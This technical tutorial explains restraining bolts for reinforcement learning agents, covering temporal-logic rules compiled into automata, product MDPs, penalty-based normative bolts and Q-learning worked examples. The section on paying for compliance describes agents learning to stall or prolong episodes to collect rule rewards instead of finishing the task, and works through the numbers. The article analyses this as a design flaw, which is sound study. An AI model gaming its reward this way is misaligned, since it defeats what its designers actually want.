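# Restraining bolts and automaton constraints on reinforcement learning agents

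## What a restraining bolt is

A restraining bolt is a component that engineers add to a learning agent so that it follows a rule while doing its task. The bolt has its own sensors, so the rule can concern things the agent cannot perceive. As the agent acts, the bolt tracks the rule with a finite automaton (a small state machine), passes the automaton's current state to the agent, and adds a reward or penalty to the agent's task reward.

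Giuseppe De Giacomo, Luca Iocchi, Marco Favorito and Fabio Patrizi, all of Sapienza University of Rome, introduced the idea in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, which they circulated as a preprint in 2018 and presented in 2019 at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. They took the name from Star Wars. The films' official databank, in its entry *Restraining Bolt*, describes a small cylinder that limits a droid's actions once someone connects it to the droid's systems. A handheld "caller" then compels the droid to stop what it is doing and report to its master. De Giacomo's bolt changes the rewards an agent learns from but, unlike the one in the films, cannot stop the agent from doing anything.

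The running example is a service robot that carries drinks and snacks at a party. The robot's state contains its position and heading and the locations of drinks, snacks and people. It can move, grasp an item and hand it over, and it earns a reward for each delivery. It cannot tell guests apart or remember who received what. Without further instruction, it learns to bring one item to any person by the shortest path.

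The host also wants each guest to receive exactly one drink and one snack, and minors to receive no alcohol. Checking this requires each guest's identity and age and a record of what each has received, none of which is in the robot's state. The serving limits depend on past events, while the alcohol rule depends on a present fact, the guest's age, that the robot does not perceive.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

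Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP:

$$M = \langle S, A, Pr, R \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $Pr(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. For the robot, a state is one arrangement of robot, items and people, and $R$ might be 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise. This $R$ is the task reward, which the agent would receive if nobody added a constraint. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

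A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. In the simplest case it assigns one action to each state:

$$\pi : S \to A$$

Some methods use policies that give a probability to each action instead.

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward $R$ that arrives $k$ steps from now has the present value

$$\gamma^k R$$

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) treats a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ as typical. At that value, a delivery twenty steps away is worth about 0.12 times as much as a delivery now. At 0.999, the value in De Giacomo's experiments, it is worth 0.98 times as much. Discounting also shrinks penalties, so a later penalty deters less.

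The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from some moment on. Because chance enters into what happens, an agent can only aim at its average, the expected return. For an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, this is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}, s_{t+i+1}) \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

An optimal policy makes this number as large as possible from every state.

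Q-learning is a common way to find such a policy without knowing $Pr$. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate. The update, as Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give it in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, comes to

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

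The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. Suppose all estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot hands over a snack, earns a reward of 1, and raises its estimate for "deliver" at that table to 0.5. The next time it steps up to the table, it earns no reward but reaches a state where the best estimate is 0.5, so its estimate for the step rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. Over many episodes, the estimates for earlier steps along the route rise in the same way.

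### Why a reward on the current state cannot express "no second drink"

When the robot is at Anna's table with a glass of juice in its gripper, its state doesn't record whether Anna has already had a drink. The reward function takes only this state and the action "deliver", so it returns the same reward for a first drink as for a second, but the rule requires different rewards.

Suppose the host has someone stand by and deduct 5 points whenever the robot serves a guest a second drink, while each delivery still earns 1 point. The robot now gets the right signal at the right moments, but it still cannot learn the rule because it cannot tell which guests have already had a drink. If a fraction $p$ of the guests it reaches have had one, serving a drink earns $1 - 5p$ points on average. Leaving later rewards aside, the robot does best to serve everybody when $p$ is below 0.2 and nobody when it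 is above. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes the same failure in a coffee robot, which may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of requests, depending on how often people ask for it and how heavily making it is penalized. The problem is partly that the reward function cannot express the rule and partly that the policy lacks the information to follow it.

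Rewards of this kind are called non-Markovian. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines the process as an ordinary MDP, except that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far as input. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards, because people frequently want to reward a pattern of behaviour over time. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi list some everyday patterns in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017): closing a door after opening it, bringing coffee only after a request, and entering a restricted area only with permission. A designer cannot write out a reward for each history because the number of possible histories is infinite.

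The solution is to add the missing fact to the state. If the state has one yes-or-no entry per guest for "has had a drink", the same host can penalize second drinks with an ordinary reward function, and the robot can learn from it. Brafman and colleagues call the enlarged process an extended MDP. Such a solution always exists outside pathological cases, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*. But entries for ten guests multiply the number of states by up to 1,024, and most solution methods slow down as the state space grows. Brafman and colleagues therefore turn the rule into a minimal automaton, which adds as little memory as the rule allows.

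Rewards based on the current state also fail to capture tasks unrelated to drinks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three general ways to define a task and proves that each includes tasks that, in some environments, no Markov reward function can capture. In one example, there are two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the forbidden one just as good, because if switching to the second action in either state alone doesn't change a policy's value, switching in both doesn't either. This is close to the second drink, where each delivery is fine and only the combination is wrong. If the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as all of them beat the forbidden one, then giving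 slightly less reward for the second action in each state works. The paper also keeps the environment fixed and leaves out rewards that depend on history, so its result does not count against adding memory to the state.

### Two sets of features from one world

Extra memory would let the robot keep track of whether Anna has already had a drink, but it would not let the robot detect anyone's age. De Giacomo and colleagues deal with both problems by giving the bolt its own sensors and leaving the robot's unchanged.

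In the formal account, a feature is any function of the state of the world, such as the robot's position or a guest's age. One feature extractor computes the features that make up the agent's state $s$. A second extractor, which belongs to the authority that imposes the rule, computes true-or-false features called fluents, such as "this guest is a minor" or "this guest has had a drink". For simplicity, the two sets share no features. The agent's designer and the authority may have worked independently, with different interests and vocabularies, but both sets describe the same world.

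As the agent acts, fluents become true and false, and the sequence of their values over one episode is the trace. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent on a grid must visit a coffee machine and then an office. It starts next to the machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and moves down twice to reach the office. The trace for these five positions is nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. It omits the agent's coordinates but is enough to determine that the agent has earned its reward. A rule in De Giacomo's scheme is a logical formula about such a trace.

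One step of the combined system goes as follows. The agent performs an action, and the world passes into a new state $w$. The agent's extractor computes $s$ from $w$, while the bolt's extractor computes the fluents $\ell$ from the same $w$. The bolt feeds $\ell$ to its automaton, which moves to a new automaton state $q$. The bolt then sends the agent $q$ and a reward. The agent chooses its next action on the basis of $s$ and $q$, and it learns from the sum

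$$R(s,a,s') + \sum_{i\,:\,\text{rule } i \text{ satisfied}} r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the amount that the authority has attached to rule $i$. The fluents themselves never reach the agent. In a shorter account, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, point out that the agent needs only one additional variable, for instance an integer, to receive $q$, and that this variable will accommodate any bolt.

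The contents of $q$ depend on the rule. For "one drink each", $q$ has to encode who has had a drink, which is the memory the robot lacked. For the ban on alcohol, it need only record whether a violation has occurred, so the robot is never told which guests are minors and has to learn from the rewards which deliveries to avoid. This is feasible in De Giacomo's set-up because people sit at tables in known, fixed positions, so the robot can use a guest's position as a proxy for age. Knowledge representation, an older approach to artificial intelligence, would have required someone to write down how the robot's coordinates relate to the guests' ages. Nobody needs to do that here, because the relation already holds in the environment where the robot learns.

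The bolt and the agent can therefore be designed with little information about each other. The bolt has no model of how the world behaves and no access to the agent's internals. Its designer needs only the order of magnitude of the task rewards, to scale the bolt's own rewards. The agent never evaluates the formula, which De Giacomo and colleagues name as the main difference from earlier work by Icarte and colleagues, where the agent did. Several agents can share a bolt, and an agent can have more than one. The robot can also stay cheap, because a face-recognition service could supply the guests' identities and ages to the bolt alone, as De Giacomo and colleagues suggest.

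The original bolt adds reward when a trace satisfies a formula. In 2024 Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, at TU Wien, introduced the normative restraining bolt, which instead subtracts a penalty for each violation and gives no reward for compliance. Their later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treats each norm as a separate objective to avoid setting the penalties by trial and error.

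### Reward, limit or block

A designer can use a rule's automaton in three ways. The first is to add the rule to the reward, as a bolt does, so that the agent weighs compliance against its task. The second is to leave the task reward unchanged and limit the expected cost of violations, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. The third is to place a shield between the agent and its environment to remove or replace any action that could lead to a violation.

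De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the agent will obey the rule, either during or after training. This is partly because they let the authority write any formula over any features, including formulas that no behaviour of the agent could satisfy. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) similarly notes that when earlier work used reward shaping to teach an agent a temporal rule, the learned policy was meant to satisfy the rule, but nothing enforced it while the agent was learning.

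A shield can offer a formal guarantee, but it usually needs information that a bolt doesn't. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe that existing shields typically assume knowledge of the safety-relevant transition probabilities, which designers seldom have. Their shield instead uses sets of possible probabilities estimated from samples. To shield the robot at the party, the host would need some estimate of how likely each of its actions is to put a glass of wine in front of a minor, whereas a bolt only has to recognise when this has happened.

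## Writing the rule as an automaton

The host's rules start out as English sentences. To load a rule into a bolt, a designer writes it as a logical formula over the fluents, and software translates the formula into an automaton. The formulas are usually written in LTLf, or linear temporal logic on finite traces. LTLf keeps the notation of LTL, which comes from the study of computer programs that may run forever, but applies it to traces that end, as an episode does.

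### The operators of LTLf

LTLf adds temporal operators to "not", "and" and "or". For each operator, the table gives a trace that satisfies a formula and one that doesn't. Every trace has three steps, and the robot hands over at most one item per step.

| Formula | Meaning | Satisfied by | Not satisfied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\bigcirc\,\text{snack}$ (next) | The robot serves a snack at the second step | nothing, snack, nothing | snack, nothing, nothing |
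| $\Diamond\,\text{snack}$ (eventually) | The robot serves a snack at some step | nothing, nothing, snack | nothing, drink, nothing |
| $\Box\,\lnot\text{drink}$ (always) | The robot never serves a drink | snack, nothing, snack | snack, nothing, drink |
| $\lnot\text{drink}\;U\;\text{snack}$ (until) | The robot serves a snack, and no drink before it | nothing, snack, drink | nothing, drink, snack |

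Only "next" and "until" need definitions of their own. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define them at step $i$ of a trace $\pi$ whose final step is $last$:

$$\pi,i \models \bigcirc\varphi \;\text{ iff }\; i < last \text{ and } \pi,i{+}1 \models \varphi$$

$$\pi,i \models \varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2 \;\text{ iff }\; \pi,j \models \varphi_2 \text{ for some } i \le j \le last, \text{ and } \pi,k \models \varphi_1 \text{ for all } i \le k < j$$

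"Eventually $\varphi$" is short for $\text{true}\;U\,\varphi$, and "always $\varphi$" is short for $\lnot\Diamond\lnot\varphi$. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step.

At the last step of a finite trace, $\bigcirc\varphi$ is false for every $\varphi$, because no next step exists. Suppose the host wants water to follow every beer, $\Box(\text{beer} \to \bigcirc\,\text{water})$. If the party ends just as the robot serves a beer, the robot has broken the rule. A designer who wants to forgive this can use "weak next", which is always true at the last step. Some LTL formulas also lose their usual meaning on finite traces. In an endless run, "always eventually at the dock" makes a robot return to its charger again and again, but on a finite trace the robot only has to be at the dock when the episode ends. "Always, if a guest orders, the robot eventually serves that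 guest" keeps its usual meaning.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, surveyed people's understanding of LTL and LTLf over three years and found several mistakes, some made by experts. Even De Giacomo and Vardi swap the two halves of "until" in their informal explanation, although their formal definition is right. An automaton will track a formula even if it is wrong, so it helps to try the formula on a few short traces before using it.

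### What LDLf adds

LTLf cannot count in cycles. For example, no LTLf formula can by itself express the rule that every second drink a guest receives must be water. The rule depends on whether the guest has had an odd or even number of drinks so far, and the designer would have to add a fluent to track that.

LDLf (linear dynamic logic on finite traces) can express it because it allows regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. In these patterns a semicolon means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "any number of times". $\langle\rho\rangle\varphi$ means that some stretch of the trace matches the pattern $\rho$ and leads to a step where $\varphi$ holds. $[\rho]\varphi$ means that every stretch matching $\rho$ leads to such a step. With $d$ for "the guest receives a drink" and $w$ for "it is water", the rule becomes

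$$\big[\,((\lnot d)^*;\, d;\, (\lnot d)^*;\, d)^*;\; (\lnot d)^*;\, d;\, (\lnot d)^*\,\big]\,(d \to w)$$

The pattern in square brackets matches any stretch with an odd number of drinks, so the formula requires that whenever the guest has had an odd number, the next drink is water.

Every LTLf formula has an LDLf equivalent. For example, "eventually $\varphi$" is $\langle\text{true}^*\rangle\varphi$ in LDLf. De Giacomo and Vardi also show that basic reasoning tasks, such as checking whether some trace satisfies a formula, are in the same complexity class for both logics. LDLf formulas are harder to read, though, and most of the rules below need only LTLf.

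### Two automata built by hand

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state. Each state and combination of fluents determines exactly one next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it ends the trace in an accepting state.

The formula for "never serve alcohol to a minor" is $\Box\lnot(a \land m)$, where $a$ means that the robot has just served alcohol and $m$ that the recipient is a minor. The formula for an ordering rule, "Anna must get a snack before any drink", is $\lnot d\;U\;n$, where $n$ means that Anna gets a snack and $d$ that she gets a drink.

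| Rule | State | Situation | Accepting | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | $q_0$ (start) | No minor has received alcohol | yes | to $q_1$ if $a \land m$; otherwise stay |
| Alcohol | $q_1$ | A minor has received alcohol | no | always stay |
| Order | $p_0$ (start) | Anna has had nothing | no | to $p_1$ if $n$; to $p_2$ if $d$; otherwise stay |
| Order | $p_1$ | Anna's snack came first | yes | always stay |
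| Order | $p_2$ | Anna's drink came first | no | always stay |

Say the robot serves a beer to an adult, juice to a minor, a beer to a minor and juice to an adult, in that order. The alcohol automaton is in $q_0$ after each of the first two deliveries and in $q_1$ after each of the other two, so it rejects the trace. $q_1$ is a sink, a state the automaton can't leave, because nothing the robot does later can undo the third delivery.

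The three states of the ordering automaton follow from the meaning of "until". At any step, $\lnot d\;U\;n$ holds if $n$ holds now, or if $d$ does not hold now and $\lnot d\;U\;n$ holds from the next step on. If Anna gets a snack, the formula is satisfied ($p_1$). If she gets neither a snack nor a drink, the same formula must hold from the next step on ($p_0$). If she gets only a drink, it can no longer be satisfied ($p_2$).

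This formula also requires the robot to serve Anna a snack eventually, which the host may not have intended. To require only that no drink comes before a snack, the designer makes $p_0$ accepting. The corresponding formula is $n\,R\,\lnot d$, which uses another operator, "release". It means that $\lnot d$ holds up to and including the step where $n$ occurs, or to the end of the trace if $n$ never occurs.

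### How large the automaton can get

De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, turn this kind of step-by-step rewriting into a general algorithm. Each state of their automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Where a formula can come true in more than one way, the automaton may have several possible next states, which makes it a nondeterministic automaton, or NFA. A formula with $n$ subformulas has up to $2^n$ such sets. But a bolt has to report one definite state, so a second procedure builds a DFA with one state for each set of NFA states. The worst case is therefore on the order of

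$$2^{2^n}$$

states, which is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. With five subformulas, the bound is already $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion.

Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, cite evidence that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice. Every DFA has a unique smallest equivalent, which software finds by merging states that accept exactly the same continuations. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites tests in which these smallest DFAs tended to be orders of magnitude smaller than the NFAs that standard tools built from the same formulas, although in theory they can be larger. In experiments for *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), the translation exceeded a 300-second limit on 30 of 1,145 formulas from a competition for synthesis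 tools.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in their 2025 paper on multi-objective learning, find that the automata for many norms, if not most, are manageable in size. The size depends mainly on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested. For a typical norm, the automaton has to distinguish only a few situations: nothing has triggered the norm, it is in force, or the agent has broken it.

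A rule about many independent facts can need many states. With ten guests, "exactly one drink each" needs a state for each of the 1,024 combinations of who has had a drink, plus one for a broken rule. Minimization cannot reduce this number, because each combination leaves a different set of guests to serve. A designer can check an automaton's size in advance with free software such as Spot. *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026), by Spot's developers, lists recent support for LTLf and DFAs, and recommends changing a formula and watching the automaton change to learn which formulas produce small automata.

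### Paying for compliance, and why it can backfire

After building the automaton, the designer has to decide which of its states affect the reward. The original bolt adds a reward at every step where the automaton is in an accepting state. This works well for a rule that gives the agent something to achieve, such as giving Anna a snack, but badly for prohibitions and conditional rules, because their automata start in an accepting state. Under the alcohol rule, the robot would receive the reward at every step as long as it had not yet served a minor, even if it did nothing.

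A rule of the form "whenever $\beta$, then $\alpha$" has the compliance specification $\Box(\beta \to \alpha)$. A trace in which $\beta$ never occurs satisfies it at every step, so an agent can earn more reward by making the episode last longer. Neufeld and colleagues saw this in their 2024 experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles.

They work through an example from their test environment, the Travelling Merchant. A merchant crosses a map, extracts ore from rocks and wood from trees, and sells the goods at a market. In dangerous areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which always fails. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and selling one earns 100. The rule forbids extracting wood, and the bolt pays $r$ for each compliant step. The small map in the example has one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. The merchant starts in the dangerous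 area and can fight its way out, take the ore and sell it (obey), do the same but also take the wood (cut wood), or keep trying to escape until it has failed 15 times, at a cost of 50 points (stall). The values of these policies are

$$V_{\text{obey}} = 50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i$$

$$V_{\text{cut}} = 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i - r\gamma^4$$

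$$V_{\text{stall}} = r\sum_{i=0}^{14}\gamma^i - 50\gamma^{15}$$

Obeying beats cutting wood if $r\gamma^4$, the payment lost at the tree, exceeds what the wood brings in, $50\gamma^4 + 100\gamma^{10}$. Dividing by $\gamma^4$ gives

$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6 = 103.14 \quad\text{at } \gamma = 0.9$$

Obeying beats stalling if the task rewards, together with the avoided loss of 50, outweigh five extra payments:

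$$r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)} = 59.99 \quad\text{at } \gamma = 0.9$$

No value of $r$ is both above 103.14 and below 59.99. Putting numbers into the formulas shows how the best policy changes as the payment rises:

| Bolt | Obey | Cut wood | Stall | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 50 per compliant step | 401 | 436 | 387 | cut wood |
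| Pays 80 per compliant step | 596 | 612 | 625 | stall |
| Pays 110 per compliant step | 792 | 787 | 863 | stall |
| Deducts 110 per violation | 75 | 71 | −10 | obey |

A lower discount factor would help. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the limits become 76.2 and 123.3, which leaves room between them. But as Neufeld and colleagues point out, the designer may already have tuned $\gamma$ for the agent's main task.

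The example makes one questionable assumption, that the wood-cutter loses the bolt's reward for only a single step. An automaton built directly from the formula would instead move to a sink and end the bolt's rewards from then on. The wood-cutter would then lose six of these rewards, and any $r$ above 22.0 would deter it. However, the merchant could still gain by stalling. If it deliberately fails to escape a few times before fighting its way out, its task rewards arrive a little later but it collects more of the bolt's rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives a higher return than obeying promptly whenever $r$ exceeds 21.6. So it is still true that no value of $r$ makes the merchant both leave the wood alone and finish its task promptly.

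De Giacomo and colleagues had already provided a way to give the reward less often. Their bolt can have a special fluent, Done, which becomes true when the episode ends, and a formula that includes it can earn its reward only then. This would work as a remedy for stalling here, though De Giacomo and colleagues don't present it as one. A single reward above 194 when the merchant sells its goods would outweigh the wood, and delay would only shrink that reward. But a merchant that has cut one tree has already lost the reward and can cut every later tree without losing anything more.

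### Penalties for violations instead

The normative restraining bolt reverses the scheme. The designer writes a violation specification, usually by negating the compliance specification, and the bolt deducts the penalty weight $r_i$ when the agent breaks rule $i$. If $F_i$ is the set of accepting states of the automaton for that violation, the agent learns from

$$R(s,a) - \sum_{i\,:\,\delta_i(q_i,\ell) \in F_i} r_i$$

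where $\delta_i(q_i,\ell)$ is the state that the automaton reaches from $q_i$ when it reads the fluents $\ell$. "Accepting" now means that the agent has broken the rule. For the alcohol rule, the two states stay as they were and only the accepting one changes, from $q_0$ to $q_1$.

Rewarding the merchant with $r$ for every step except a violation is equivalent to giving it $r$ on every step and deducting $r$ for each violation. The constant reward would make no difference if all episodes had the same length, but the merchant can prolong the episode, so the reward gives it a reason to stall. Without the constant reward, the penalty must still exceed 103.14 for the merchant to leave the wood alone, but it has no upper limit because stalling earns nothing. Neufeld and colleagues, who extend normative bolts to deep learning in a 2026 paper, note that a 2024 method by Xiao, Li and Wang still rewards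 compliance with a temporal formula and so can encourage the same stalling.

In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining a duty by its breach, analysing "you ought to do $\alpha$" as "if you fail to do $\alpha$, a sanction necessarily follows". This suits LTLf, which has no formula for "ought". An LTLf formula can only describe what happens in a trace, so the bolt uses a formula to describe the breach and a number as the sanction.

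Neufeld and colleagues specify three kinds of duty. In each, $\beta$ is the trigger, $\alpha$ is what the agent must do or maintain, and $\delta$ is the event that ends the duty.

| Duty | Example | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | If the guest is a minor ($\beta$), the drink contains no alcohol ($\alpha$) | $\Diamond(\beta \land \lnot\alpha)$ |
| Maintenance | After a guest reports a nut allergy ($\beta$), the tray stays free of nuts ($\alpha$) until that guest leaves ($\delta$) | $\Diamond(\beta \land (\lnot\delta\;U\;\lnot\alpha))$ |
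| Deadline | After a guest orders ($\beta$), the robot serves that guest ($\alpha$) before the kitchen closes ($\delta$) | $\Diamond(\beta \land (\lnot\alpha\;U\;\delta))$ |

Under the deadline formula, serving the guest at the same step the kitchen closes is too late. If the kitchen never closes during the episode, the robot commits no violation even if it never serves the guest.

The merchant's "early" rule is of this type. Once the merchant is at home, it must reach the market before sunset or lose 50 points. Without any norms, it learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight in the dangerous areas. With the rule, it learned a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

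Formulas in the normative bolt can also refer to the agent's actions, whereas those in the original bolt describe only the state of the world. Many norms require this. For example, a norm could forbid the merchant to extract wood next to a tree but still allow it to stand there.

### Resetting the automaton after a violation

A violation specification begins with "eventually", so after one breach it remains true for the rest of the trace and the automaton stays in its accepting sink. If the bolt deducts the penalty at every step in that state, the agent keeps losing points even after it stops misbehaving. With a single deduction, later breaches add no penalty. In both cases, the agent's actions no longer affect its penalties after the first breach, so it has no reason to obey.

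Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton. After a breach of an immediate or deadline duty, it returns to its start state. After a breach of a maintenance duty, it returns to the state it was in just before, because the duty is still in force. If the robot puts nuts on the tray while the allergic guest is present, the bolt deducts the penalty and the automaton goes back to "allergy reported". A return to the start would erase the allergy, and the robot could then carry nuts freely. In 2024 the resets were an extra mechanism on top of the model. The 2025 paper builds them into the transition rule:

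$$q' = \begin{cases} \delta(q,\ell) & \text{if } \delta(q,\ell) \text{ is not accepting} \\ q_0 & \text{if it is accepting and the duty is immediate or a deadline} \\ q & \text{if it is accepting and the duty is one of maintenance} \end{cases}$$

The automaton now never enters an accepting state, and the bolt deducts the penalty for any transition that would have led there. For an immediate duty, this leaves only the start state. The alcohol rule then adds no memory to the robot and only penalizes each forbidden delivery.

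### Exceptions and duties that follow a breach

Norms often have exceptions, or permissions, which the bolt handles by adding a reward that cancels the penalty. In the "environmentally friendly" case, the merchant loses 100 points whenever it extracts wood, but regains them if it had no wood at the time. It learned to take wood exactly once. The merchant cannot earn the reward without also incurring the penalty, because the exception's conditions include those of the violation. The reward must equal the penalty, because a reward of 150 would give the merchant a net gain of 50 points for using the permission.

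This works only for exceptions the designer has foreseen. Tulcan's TU Wien thesis, *Built to Behave* (2026), proposes another bolt that treats norms as arising from human values and permits a violation when the values behind the norm justify it.

Some duties arise only when the agent has already broken another rule, as when someone who causes damage has to pay for it. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and they are hard to express well in a single formula. In the "pacifist" case, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it must surrender its goods instead of fighting. If a designer joins the two compliance specifications with "and", entering a dangerous area makes the whole formula false, whether or not the merchant then surrenders. The duty to surrender therefore adds nothing, because a merchant that stays out already satisfies it.

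Separate penalties avoid this. The merchant loses 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender during an attack, so it loses nothing if it stays out, 5 if it enters and surrenders, and 125 if it enters and fights. Neufeld and colleagues set the environment to keep the merchant moving toward the market, which forced it through one dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, it surrendered its goods there and then avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through that area had more resources. They note that without resets it would not have avoided the second area, since after the first breach it would have been punished either way. They found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error, and their 2025 algorithm later calculated that 2.9 and 67.7 would be enough.

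## Joining the automaton to the learning agent

The agent has to learn from the automaton while learning its task. De Giacomo and colleagues combine the agent's state and the states of all the automata into one larger state. On this larger state, the bolt's rewards no longer depend on history, so an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can handle them.

### The product MDP

The construction starts from the agent's process $\langle S, A, Pr, R\rangle$ and the bolt's formulas with their rewards, $(\varphi_1, r_1), \dots, (\varphi_m, r_m)$. The agent does not know $Pr$ or $R$ and learns about them only by acting.

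1. Software compiles each formula $\varphi_i$ into its smallest DFA, with states $Q_i$, transition function $\delta_i$ and accepting states $F_i$.
2. A state of the combined process is a tuple $(q_1, \dots, q_m, s)$, with one entry for each automaton and one for the agent.
3. After each action $a$, the agent is in a new state $s'$, and every automaton reads the new fluents $\ell'$ and moves to $q_i' = \delta_i(q_i, \ell')$.
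4. The agent receives its task reward plus the reward of every rule whose automaton is now in an accepting state:

$$R''(q_1,\dots,q_m,s,a,q_1',\dots,q_m',s') = R(s,a,s') + \sum_{i\,:\,q_i' \in F_i} r_i$$

Joining the automata to the agent's MDP gives a product MDP with state space $Q_1 \times \dots \times Q_m \times S$ and the same actions as the original. If a bolt has two rules worth 10 and 4, and a delivery worth 1 leaves only the first rule's automaton in an accepting state, the robot receives 10 + 1 = 11.

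To the agent, the bolt is part of the environment. The agent receives the automaton states with the rest of its input, and since it doesn't know the transition probabilities, it cannot tell beforehand which automaton state an action will lead to. Nobody has to write out the product MDP, and the agent learns as if its environment were one.

De Giacomo's team took the construction from *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018), which also describes a version that rewards only complete traces. This version relies on a fluent like Done, which a special "stop" action makes true. The agent then has to make as many formulas as possible true at the same moment, because it gets no reward for a formula that was true earlier but has since become false.

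### Why the agent needs the automaton state

Suppose the robot stands at Anna's table with plenty of snacks and drinks on its tray. It makes two deliveries, each with a task reward of 1, and then the episode ends. The host wants Anna to get a snack first and a drink second, which is written $n \land \bigcirc d$ in LTLf. The bolt gives a reward of 10 when this happens. The automaton has four states: "start", "halfway" (the snack came first), "satisfied" and "failed". Let $\gamma$ be 0.9.

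The robot's own state is the same before both deliveries. If it sees nothing else, a policy that assigns one action to each state serves the same item twice and never earns the 10, for a return of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. A policy that chooses at random does a little better. If it serves a snack with probability $p$ each time, it gets the order right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most one quarter, so its expected return is at most

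$$1.9 + 0.9 \times 10 \times 0.25 = 4.15$$

A robot that receives the automaton state can serve a snack in "start" and a drink in "halfway". Its return is $1 + 0.9 \times 11 = 10.9$. The available rewards are the same in all three cases.

In an example this small, a designer could have thought of "halfway" without using logic. De Giacomo and colleagues consider this possible in very simple cases but virtually impossible in general, because a rule may require exponentially many extra features.

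### The training loop

De Giacomo's team train the agent in simulation, with separate programs for the simulated world, the bolt and the agent. With Q-learning, the loop looks like this:

```
compile each formula φ_i into an automaton        (once)
for each episode:
    reset the world and all automata; read s and q = (q_1, ..., q_m)
    until the episode ends:
        a  ← usually the action with the highest Q((q,s), a),
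             sometimes a random one
        perform a; read s' and the task reward R   (agent's sensors)
        read the fluents ℓ'                        (bolt's sensors)
        q_i' ← δ_i(q_i, ℓ') for each i             (bolt)
        r  ← R + the sum of r_i over all i with q_i' accepting
        Q((q,s), a) ← Q((q,s), a)
             + α [ r + γ max_a' Q((q',s'), a') − Q((q,s), a) ]
        (q,s) ← (q',s')
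```

At the end of an episode, the term for future reward is zero. Take Anna's table with all estimates at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, and suppose that in the first episode the robot happens to serve a snack and then a drink. The snack earns 1, which raises the estimate for "snack" in "start" to 0.5. The drink earns $1 + 10 = 11$, which raises the estimate for "drink" in "halfway" to 5.5. If the robot serves a snack first in the next episode as well, the update is

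$$Q(\text{start}, \text{snack}) \leftarrow 0.5 + 0.5\,[\,1 + 0.9 \times 5.5 - 0.5\,] = 3.225$$

The bolt has given no reward for the snack itself, but the snack's estimated value has begun to rise towards its true value of 10.9. The estimate for serving a drink first can never exceed 1.9.

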